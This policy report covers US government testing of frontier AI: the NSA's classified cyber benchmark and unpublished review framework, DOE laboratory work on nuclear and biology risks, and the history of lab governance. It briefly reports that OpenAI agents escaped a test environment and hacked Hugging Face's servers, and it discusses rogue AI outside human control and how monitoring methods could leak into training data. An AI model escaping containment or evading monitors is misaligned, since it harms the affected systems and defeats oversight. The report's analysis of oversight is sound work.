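On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The statement did not cover the benchmark, so it is not publicly known whether the NSA finished it on time.

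The next day, officials presented the framework to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). People briefed on the meetings described the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, a covered model is a closed one, which outsiders cannot download, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define those abilities or risks. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

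Five weeks later, companies were working largely from memory because the White House had not let them copy or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean." Companies also still did not know how to start a review or who would see their models.

The NSA's own role has been only slightly more visible. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27, "We want access to all the models." He described many conversations with developers but did not say whether any had supplied an unreleased model, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) found that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions*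 (2026).

The order's other main project started sooner. On July 14 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House did not name the companies involved.

Meanwhile, the government was influencing releases by other means. In the June dispute over Mythos and Fable, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with export controls. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it released the model broadly in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing, since a company that has watched Anthropic's models disappear from the market will take any request seriously. This fairly describes the pressure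 on companies, but it is little evidence about the NSA as a tester. Both episodes began before the framework existed, and the order gives the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls, only a consulting role.

### What an intelligence agency offers

A test of hacking ability is limited by what its designers know about hacking. Anyone can build a benchmark from published flaws and techniques, but the NSA also knows methods that governments keep secret, so it can check whether a model has worked one out independently. Keeping the test secret also stops developers from training a model on its questions.

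The agency also has recent experience with AI models on tasks that are closer to real use than benchmarks are. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

An unreleased frontier model is valuable enough for a foreign spy service to try to steal it. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract such attacks. This risk is a reason to choose a host with cleared staff and secure computers, and the NSA already has both.

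The NSA is also in better condition than its main partner, CISA, which has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The NSA has mostly escaped deep cuts. But in 2025 it went through what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge of its leaders, so moving testing from a standards agency to an intelligence agency does not protect it from politics. New experts may also be slow to arrive. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, broadly welcomed the White House's executive order on AI, but in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, O'Brien cautioned that hiring and security clearances move "at the speed of bureaucracy."

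### What critics object to

Companies may not learn how the NSA has judged their models, because the government has to share its assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for answering a developer. WSGR Data Advisor expects developers to have little ability to contest a designation based on a secret record. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that developers can decline the program but not the designation. A model designated for its hacking ability would also be a strong candidate for export controls.

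The public knows even less. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies, though not the NSA, for the framework's text, the participants' names and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen and that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify. Companies left out of the program cannot find out why. Secrecy may also favor large developers. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published.

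The administration defends withholding the framework by saying that participation is voluntary and that the order does not require publication. Both points are true, but neither is a reason to keep the framework secret. There are good reasons to keep test questions and unrepaired software flaws secret, but the case is much weaker for a description of how to apply for a review. Protect Democracy is not asking for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

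Another objection is that the benchmark covers only cyber abilities. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the designation to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and models' ability to do AI research on their own. The leaked definition refers generally to national security risks, so it may be broad enough to include these. The NIST center and its partners in the TRAINS taskforce do test for chemical and biological dangers, but a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at biology could still fall below the NSA's threshold.

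The review takes place shortly before release, when models are nearly finished, which leaves another gap. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review would probably have come too late to prevent this. O'Brien had warned in June that companies often use their most capable models internally long before release, or never release them, and urged the NSA to include such models in its benchmarking. The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

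Bearman also worried about the length of the review, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short periods companies gave them. He recommended letting qualified third parties share the work, since the order appears to give them no role.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The agency that decides whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool therefore also wants to use such tools, and it would learn of software flaws that it might prefer to exploit rather than report. It might play down the risks of releasing a model it is eager to use, or exaggerate them to keep an advantage over foreign rivals.

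Kosiba responded to concerns about the NSA's use of AI by saying that people will always "double-, triple-check" that it complies with the law. That addresses unlawful surveillance but not a conflict of interest in testing. A better defense is that the NSA protects networks as well as attacking them, and that the order requires its director to consult officials outside the agency. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this consultation limits the director.

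The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which could also make companies reluctant to work with it. In February, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The two have since fought in court. Anthropic has made exceptions for the NSA, but a developer might still hesitate to give an unreleased model to an agency whose parent department is punishing it.

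### Did the order stop the NIST center from publishing?

The order does not restrict what NIST may publish. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly gave the center a separate instruction in June to halt its public reports. According to a Wall Street Journal article relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, this was meant as a pause while agencies carried out the order, and the center was to continue its evaluations internally. Some officials reportedly thought that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

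The center continued to report on Chinese models after the reported instruction. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 used market data from July 17, more than a month later (CAISI, 2026).

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is more revealing because it covers the abilities that the NSA is supposed to measure in secret. The British and American centers tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a letter of August 13, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI's results were no longer being published, but he also cited this evaluation.

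The instruction therefore seems to have affected only reports on the leading American models, which were already rare. The center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, so the instruction probably banned something the center had done only occasionally.

Some of the NSA's supporters want the center to publish more. In a June 26 letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the White House to let the center publish its research where possible. Budd, a Republican, wanted the agency and the center to work together.

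### Matching the host to the secret

The need for secrecy is a good reason to have the NSA write and run a hacking test, but not to keep the rest of the program secret. The order classified the benchmark and left the framework unclassified, but the White House then withheld both. A government that chooses a host for its ability to keep secrets therefore needs to specify in advance what the host and its partners must publish, such as the rules for taking part, the number of models tested and how long each review took.

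Useful findings can also become public without exposing the test, as with the Kimi K3 assessment. Within roughly six weeks of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and outside evaluators published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' activity.

Someone other than the tester still needs to check results that must stay secret. Members of Congress and inspectors with clearances could do part of this checking, but they would need technical help to tell a sound test from a poor one. A second team of cleared scientists, perhaps from the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, could repeat a sample of the NSA's tests and look for dangers the agency had missed.

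## AI risk work at the Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department (DOE) began testing a frontier model for nuclear dangers in April 2024, two years before the NSA became the lead agency for classified testing. Since then, its laboratories have also studied whether a chatbot helps beginners do practical biology and searched AI models for security weaknesses. Ten of the laboratories contribute to TRAINS, the taskforce that the NIST center chairs. Most of the laboratories' AI work, however, has little to do with risk.

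### Testing Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and for the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. In 2024 it agreed to assess whether Anthropic's Claude models could help spread nuclear weapons. Anthropic said a private company would find this risk hard to judge alone because the information involved is so sensitive.

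Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), NNSA tests models this way to learn how they could help a country or a non-state group develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's account omits the testers' findings, so the public does not know how much Claude could have helped.

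NNSA and Anthropic then built a filter, an AI model that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA used what it had learned from the red teaming to write a list of warning signs, which it kept at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. They used the list to build the filter, which works during a conversation. It should let through a student's question about how a reactor works but catch a request for help with a weapon.

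NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on invented conversations. Anthropic took sample prompts from NNSA and generated more, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter, NNSA checked the results against the intended labels, and Anthropic made corrections before repeating the process.

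In this test, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. That is a small sample for measuring false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low false alarm rate could send reviewers far more innocent users than suspects.

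The filter produced some false alarms once Anthropic tried it on real conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to August 21, 2025, when the filter covered a limited amount of traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the filter flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic corrected these errors with another tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognize a discussion of current events. The filter also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. That is a fair test of the filter outside the laboratory, but the red teamers used deliberately worrying prompts, and someone hiding their purpose would be harder to catch.

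All these results come from Anthropic, which gave no error rate for real conversations. The test prompts and the filter were also both based on NNSA's advice, so the test could not reveal a danger that NNSA had left out. Even so, NNSA condensed its knowledge of weapons into a list that Anthropic could lawfully read and use. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other leading developers through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body.

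The project is only partly evidence for housing this research in the laboratories. Anthropic thanked both NNSA and the laboratories without explaining how they divided the work, and it credited the red teaming to staff at NNSA, a government agency that employs civil servants. As with TRAINS, an agency dealt with the company and could call on the laboratories' experts.

### Los Alamos and OpenAI test beginners in a biology laboratory

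In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether AI could help people do hands-on biological work. Earlier studies had mostly tested written answers. OpenAI, for example, had given 100 people questions about creating biological threats and let some use GPT-4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such research, describes the benefit as mild at most and not statistically significant. But a good written answer is weak evidence of practical ability, since many laboratory skills come only with practice.

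OpenAI (2024) planned to test experts and novices using GPT-4o, a model that could look at their equipment through a camera and talk to them. The tasks would be safe substitutes for more dangerous work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) noted that President Biden's AI order had asked the national laboratories to help evaluate frontier models, and that Los Alamos had set up its own group on AI risks. Trump revoked the order six months later, but the study went ahead.

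The eventual study was more modest than the announcement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had no experience of laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet without AI. All ten tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, a harmless and common procedure that took about three days. Anyone who failed could try again.

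| | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and a chemical test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but by two people at most. If the model had made no difference at all, random assignment would still have produced a first-attempt result at least this favorable to ChatGPT about a quarter of the time. (One sentence in the paper implies a lower count for the internet group's second attempt, but the totals and the individual results match the table above.)

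Other features of the design make the numbers hard to interpret. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so some may have finished because of the expert. The task was also too easy, because a study has little room to detect an improvement if most people can manage without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged these problems and concluded only that the results were consistent with the model improving people's skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a summary for the public, was less careful and stated that the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills.

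The researchers learned more from watching the participants. In early trials, people found the version of ChatGPT with video and voice distracting and mostly fell back on the written instructions. It also kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The team switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, although its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. These observations suggested that if beginners depend on a model to explain unfamiliar equipment, developers could limit such help when there are signs of misuse.

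The study also shows how slow such research is. Seventeen months passed between the announcement and the paper, and by then o1 had been on the market for a year. Romero-Severson and colleagues accepted that nobody can repeat an experiment like this for every new model. They recommended a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps people, followed by automated tests based on the results. A developer could run those tests on each new model in much less time.

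They were less convincing when they argued that people differ too much, and success is too hard to measure, for studies of this kind to aim for statistical significance. A larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), was soon conducted in the way they considered impractical. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on five laboratory tasks related to a biological threat. Those with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the tasks, though they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

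The review of biosecurity research compares this result with a 2026 study of work done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI therefore seemed to help novices far more with analysis than with physical work. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so neither result reliably indicates the current risk, but the larger trial is much better evidence about the models of its time than the Los Alamos pilot is.

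The pilot did not need a weapons laboratory. It used ordinary equipment and no secrets, and a university with similar funding could have done the same experiment. Its authors expected most future studies to recruit college students. Los Alamos did have biologists, a review board for research on people, and an internal research fund it could spend at its own discretion. The laboratory paid for the work from that fund, so the researchers did not need a grant from OpenAI or a new program from Congress.

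### Security research at Oak Ridge, and little on alignment

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has the most visible permanent group. It founded the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023, with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security among its partners. The laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* lists four initial subjects: cybersecurity, biometrics (identifying people by features such as their faces), analysis of maps and satellite images, and detection of nuclear proliferation.

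Much of the center's work concerns attacks on AI. An attacker can slip false examples into a model's training data, or put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognize it. The center looks for such weaknesses before an agency relies on a model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes assessments of a model and the hardware, data and people around it. The center can also use Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, to test a model with many inputs at once. *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the center introduced software for this purpose in March.

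Livermore has a related facility, the AI Assurance Testbed, which checks whether models are secure and reliable enough to use in the energy system. DOE's cybersecurity office leads it. This research is useful because an attack on a model that helps run the power grid could cause real harm. But it is mostly about protecting AI from people, and a model that resists every outside attack could still deceive its users or pursue goals that nobody gave it.

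The laboratories appear to have done little work on alignment and loss of control. Individual scientists may be working on these subjects, but no laboratory has a program as visible as CAISER. The clearest interest comes from three authors associated with Los Alamos. In their proposal, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warned that a powerful AI outside human control could threaten the United States as seriously as a hostile country could. Such an AI might not fear punishment, so deterrence might not work on it.

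They called for monitoring to complement the companies' own, and for a computer cut off from all networks on which researchers could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They also wanted the government to prepare response teams in advance and to be more careful about what it publishes, because developers train models on public text, including discussions of how to detect a misbehaving model. They compared publishing such discussions to handing an enemy one's war plans.

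A national laboratory would be a reasonable place for the isolated computer, since its staff already run machines that must not connect to outside networks. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes the idea look more practical than it may have in 2025. But the paper describes a need, not an existing project.

### What only these sites can do

The strongest reason to use a weapons laboratory is legal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, which is secret until the government decides to release it, even if no official has reviewed or marked it. People may see it only if they have the right clearance and need it for their work. An AI company therefore cannot simply hire retired weapon designers to write test questions and answers for its model.

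Few people outside NNSA's laboratories have designed a nuclear weapon or can test their knowledge against data from past experiments. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), a recorded talk with Livermore's director Kim Budil, that companies will not build AI tools for the laboratories' weapons work because there is fortunately "no commercial market for nuclear weapons." Without such a market, companies and universities also have no ordinary reason to train people in the subject.

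In September 2025 DOE's laboratories operated the three fastest supercomputers in the world. If a laboratory installs a model on a classified machine, its scientists can ask the model questions that they could not send to a company's servers. They can also give it classified documents to test whether it could combine them with its own knowledge in a dangerous way.

These machines are fast but inconvenient to use. Budil complained that Livermore buys smart equipment and then removes the parts that let it communicate, and that scientists sometimes cannot get their data off it. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the government had little ability to use the most powerful models for important defense work, mainly because it lacked suitable computers and could not buy quickly enough. Delays in installing a new model also prevent a laboratory from testing it before release.

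These are strong reasons to test AI models for nuclear risks at NNSA's laboratories. They also apply to some classified work on chemical and biological weapons, though other agencies have experts in those subjects. They do not apply to most alignment research, which seldom needs nuclear secrets or weapons expertise.

### Where safety ranks in the laboratories' AI agenda

Developing safe and trustworthy models was one of four parts of DOE's first large AI plan, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), published in July 2024. The other parts were preparing scientific data for AI, building computers, and applying AI to DOE's missions. A Senate bill would have authorized the program, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

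DOE's main AI program is now the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In its first year it grew to 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Dille (2026) reported in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* that the laboratories were already using AI agents and that DOE was working toward a broader network of them. Because the mission treats AI as a tool for science, it can succeed without finding out whether AI is dangerous, except where a failure would spoil the science.

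DOE's 2025 strategy has a similar emphasis. It highlights 22 examples of AI use, including designing materials, controlling fusion experiments and speeding up permits. Only two involve testing models for risk: the Livermore testbed and a program that helps assess the nuclear risks of outside companies' models. Risk testing would probably have a larger place if it were a leading purpose of DOE's AI work, although a list of uses will favor useful applications, and the strategy mentions NNSA's red teaming elsewhere.

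The budget is harder to interpret. The table shows the main figures from the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of DOE | $49.10 billion | $53.91 billion | +10% |
| NNSA | $25.40 billion | $32.80 billion | +29% |
| Weapons work within NNSA | $20.38 billion | $27.44 billion | +35% |
| Nonproliferation within NNSA | $2.37 billion | $2.39 billion | +1% |
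| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | −13% |
| Office of AI and Quantum | none | $1.20 billion | new |

The Office of AI and Quantum would coordinate the Genesis Mission and pay for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The American Institute of Physics explained that the office's $1.2 billion is not part of DOE's total because it would come from money that Congress had already given to hydrogen projects. The House Science Committee instead described it as money moved from the Office of Science, whose budget would fall by nearly as much. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. The House spending bill would give the new office nothing and the Office of Science $8.53 billion, slightly more than in 2026.

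FedScoop reported an announcement of $320 million for Genesis in December 2025, followed by a call for projects worth at least $293 million. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported $159 million in awards the following October. These amounts may overlap, so their sum could overstate the total. IFP found that most of the funding comes from DOE's regular budget and the laboratories' internal research funds, and that a 2025 law provided another $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for NNSA. One of those internal funds paid for the Los Alamos biology study. If Genesis takes more of this money, scientists who want to study AI risk may have less to apply for.

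DOE's summary of its accounts has no line for AI risk work, so the share spent on it can't be calculated from official figures. The testing of AI models for nuclear risks may fall under nonproliferation, where the budget would barely grow, but that account also pays for securing nuclear material worldwide. The known projects are small. One was a study of ten volunteers, and another needed some weapons experts' time and a few hundred test prompts. By comparison, 1% of the request for the new AI and quantum office would slightly exceed the NIST center's 2026 budget.

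The laboratories' leaders worry about AI mainly because of what other countries will do with it. In the June 2026 talk, Budil and Mason spent much of their time on how slowly their institutions adopt AI compared with what it can do. Mason argued that AI will make rivals harder to watch by letting them skip the visible stages of research, so the laboratories should push AI as far as they can themselves to learn what is possible. Budil said the laboratories can study harmful uses and suggest sensible precautions, but should avoid restraining the technology in ways that slow innovation.

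Mason's argument is reasonable for weapons, because a laboratory that has tried a method is best placed to judge whether an enemy could use it. But it is a poor guide to alignment. Using AI agents intensively may reveal some of their faults, but a laboratory rushing to adopt them may not stop to investigate.

### Testing the companies that supply the laboratories

The laboratories depend on the same companies whose models they test. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. Laboratory scientists try companies' models early at DOE events, and Mason reported that his researchers want easier partnerships with the leading developers and more use of their tools. A damaging report about a model could put some of this access at risk, or the scientists could fear that it would.

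Budil wants the laboratories to have a closer relationship with the leading AI companies. At an event hosted by OpenAI, she described the companies as peers of the laboratories, more like academic partners than suppliers. She said the laboratories now spend their time worrying about conflicts of interest and about treating companies equally, a model she called "just dumb in this environment." She would like staff to move back and forth between the laboratories and the companies.

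She was talking about joint research, and her point is fair there. Rules written for buying equipment can slow down a project that benefits both sides, and laboratory scientists will not stay at the forefront of AI if they cannot work with the people who build it. Testing is different because a scientist who may soon work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. The FFRDC rules require objectivity, which matters most when a finding is unwelcome to a partner.

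The record so far shows no sign of a biased result. Los Alamos paid for its own study, disclosed that OpenAI had provided the model and technical help, and published the story of the imaginary red buttons. But nothing in that study could have delayed a release or cost OpenAI much money. In the nuclear project, Anthropic itself announced the filter's accuracy, and NNSA's findings about the model stayed private. Neither project tested whether a laboratory would publish a serious finding if the company objected.

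Some safeguards are fairly simple. A laboratory could keep its testers separate from the staff who arrange access to models, and bar testers for a time from joining a company whose models they have tested. DOE could also deal with the companies itself, as NNSA did with Anthropic, so that the laboratory's scientists do not have to protect a relationship with them. These measures would slow the movement of people that Budil wants, at least for the few who do testing.

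Closer partnerships also create security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), focuses mainly on two kinds of secrets. One is a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copies the weights of an unreleased model gets most of what the developer paid for. The other is information about nuclear work, including unclassified details that would still interest a foreign government.

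The classified weapons systems run on isolated networks, but CSIS expects much of the joint AI work to take place on the ordinary research computers, shared data stores and cloud services around them. An intruder trying to steal a company's model could come across information related to nuclear weapons. The government might also mistake the theft for spying on the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully than to an ordinary commercial break-in. If the laboratories' defenses are strong, attackers may go after a partner with weaker ones. Hackers linked to China have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data from other targets.

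Laboratories, universities and companies would share scientific data through the planned American Science Cloud. CSIS recommended strict approval and identity checks for anyone using the cloud, and wanted the most sensitive data to stay at the laboratories. It also urged Congress to renew the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.

Security can also be a reason for AI companies to work with the government. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommended joint investment in protecting AI, because developers face threats from foreign states that no company can handle alone. The risk a partnership adds depends on its form. A small test on an isolated machine uses the laboratories' strengths and exposes little, while a broad research partnership, with many institutions sharing data through the cloud, creates most of the risks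 that CSIS describes. This is another reason to keep testing apart from the rest of a laboratory's work with AI companies.

### A unit shielded from the laboratories themselves

Generous and colleagues proposed a new organization inside the laboratories, protected from the "structural, cultural, and policy barriers" that tie the laboratories to old ways of working. Generous worked in Los Alamos's National Security AI Office and Cook in its center for national security studies, while Pruet was a guest scientist there. Their account casts some doubt on the idea that freedom in management is the laboratories' main advantage, since staff should be the first to notice it.

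Their argument starts with the pace of defense planning. Designers expect some submarines and missiles to stay in service until late in this century, and even a modest change to a warhead usually takes about ten years. Planners could manage this while science advanced at a roughly predictable speed, but AI has made that speed unpredictable. For the most complex proteins, the accuracy of structure predictions rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI model AlphaFold achieved within a few years.

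The authors also pointed to the falling cost of testing ideas for hard problems. A small team of experts might spend a year and perhaps a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Most will be worthless, but a single success is enough where answers are easy to check. A rival could therefore find a new weapon or a flaw in American defenses by making an enormous number of attempts, and the United States could not know what such a search would find without running one itself.

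They concluded that the laboratories need an "AI Factory for Defense Science," with enough computing power to run agents on this scale. It would develop defenses, and it would also be used for national security evaluations in the short period between a company creating a powerful model and similar models spreading widely. The new organization would test ways of working with AI, train staff and push the rest of the laboratory to change, while staying close to the laboratory's missions.

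The paper is mainly a plan for adopting AI in defense science. A safety research group would need different protection, because it would have to be able to conclude that a model is unsafe even when the rest of the laboratory wants to use it. A unit responsible for spreading AI through the laboratory would be badly placed to do that. The paper also does not explain who would shield the organization, or how it could be insulated from the laboratory while staying closely tied to its missions. Los Alamos's AI office helped fund the paper and might well gain from the proposal.

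Still, the directors agreed with much of the diagnosis, and people seldom volunteer that their own institution is too slow. Budil said that Livermore was changing fast but was "still too slow." She said its researchers had embraced AI, but the people responsible for weapons were more cautious because their mistakes have grave consequences. The support staff were enthusiastic but did not know what was possible. Such caution is appropriate for certifying warheads, but it becomes a problem when the laboratory has 30 days to test a model that will be out of date in six months.

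A new unit could escape a laboratory's habits more easily than it could escape outside rules. One of the directors complained of "too much top-down engineering" in how Washington decides what work gets done and how each dollar is spent. If that is the main obstacle, moving people into a separate group within Los Alamos or Livermore would not remove it, because the group would have the same sponsor and depend on the same appropriations.

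## How much freedom the laboratories really have

The director who complained about Washington's control over each dollar, and the Los Alamos authors who wanted a shielded unit, were repeating an old grievance. In the four decades before 2015, more than 50 commissions, panels and studies examined the DOE laboratories. The Lab Commission, a nine-member body that Congress set up to review the laboratories, reported in its *Executive Report* (2015) that these reviews had kept making much the same criticisms without bringing about comprehensive change. If the critics were right, an AI safety team at a laboratory would have less freedom than the laboratory's legal form suggests.

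### The sponsor decides what, the laboratory decides how

In principle, an FFRDC's sponsor chooses the work and the operator decides how to do it. DOE might ask, for example, whether a new AI model could help someone enrich uranium. The laboratory would choose the specialists, write the questions and decide how often to repeat each test. DOE would judge the results without supervising every step.

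This arrangement depends on trust, and the Lab Commission blamed both sides for losing it. Laboratories hid some of their dealings with Congress and other agencies, reported problems late and quietly started programs in new fields. DOE did not trust the laboratories to keep it informed, so it added milestones, restricted budgets and told them how to do the work.

Poor management by a few contractors also led DOE to write more rules for all of them. The commission accepted that DOE needs its own rules for nuclear, hazardous and classified work. But DOE had also written its own rules for personnel matters, business services and other low-risk activities. Almost any official in the chain could refuse a request, while only the most senior could approve it. Each level tended to add its own margin of safety, so decisions became very cautious.

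### What the official reviews found

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary commissioned the first and most radical review from a task force under Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola. Its 23 members, mostly from business and universities, spent ten months on it. In the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), they blamed Congress for overly prescriptive management and DOE for excessive oversight. They found that this raised overhead costs, hurt morale and caused "gross inefficiencies." Staff at every level spent so much effort on compliance that research suffered, and DOE treated each laboratory as a collection of separate projects with separate managers.

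Galvin's task force wanted DOE to become a "world class customer" that pays for results without telling the laboratories how to get them (Yarris, *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories*, 1995). It also proposed going well beyond the contractor model and turning the laboratories into corporations (APS News, *Galvin Commission Proposes "Bold" Alternative for DOE Labs*, 1995). Contractors still run the laboratories for DOE three decades later.

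The task force also criticized the laboratories. It thought their budget was larger than their traditional missions required, and that they were looking for new missions to avoid shrinking. It said they could apply their expertise to new problems but should not expand into fields that others already handled well. By that standard, much alignment research would be hard to justify at a laboratory.

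The next major review covered only the nuclear weapons program. Congress created a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. The panel presented interim findings at a March 2014 hearing, recorded in the House Subcommittee on Strategic Forces' *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2014), and finished its work that November. It found the program's governance "inefficient and ineffective," according to the National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2017). It had warned earlier that NNSA was heading toward a crisis unless strong leaders changed its course, as ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 13* reported.

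A congressional advisory panel made 19 main recommendations (Mies, *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, 2016). One was to move NNSA, a separately organized agency within DOE, back into the department proper (ExchangeMonitor, *Augustine Confident in NNSA Governance Panel Recommendations*, 2014). The panel also wanted fewer budget categories. It criticized the contractors' performance fees because they encouraged officials to check individual transactions instead of judging whether a laboratory was achieving its goals.

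Over about a year, members of the Lab Commission visited all 17 laboratories, interviewed staff at more than 100 offices and heard 85 witnesses. They also collected figures on how DOE divides the laboratories' money. In fiscal year 2014, DOE had split the single appropriation for nuclear weapons into 1,278 pots by the time it reached individual sites, or 2,369 including money from earlier years. The Office of Science had only slightly fewer.

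Some of this fragmentation came from Congress. When NNSA wanted to move more than $5 million or 10% of a main budget line, whichever was lower, it needed congressional approval, which took three to six months. Stopgap funding laws made the fragmentation worse. In one example from DOE staff, a change in the law raised the number of controlled categories during periods of stopgap funding from 30 to more than 300. A small AI team would seldom need to move $5 million, but its money could easily be in a budget category it could not use for an urgent test.

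Inspections were another burden, especially at the weapons laboratories. DOE's local office at Livermore made more than 1,000 walk-throughs a year on top of its formal assessments. Elsewhere DOE had begun to rely more on laboratories' own monitoring systems, and some local offices had halved their staff as a result.

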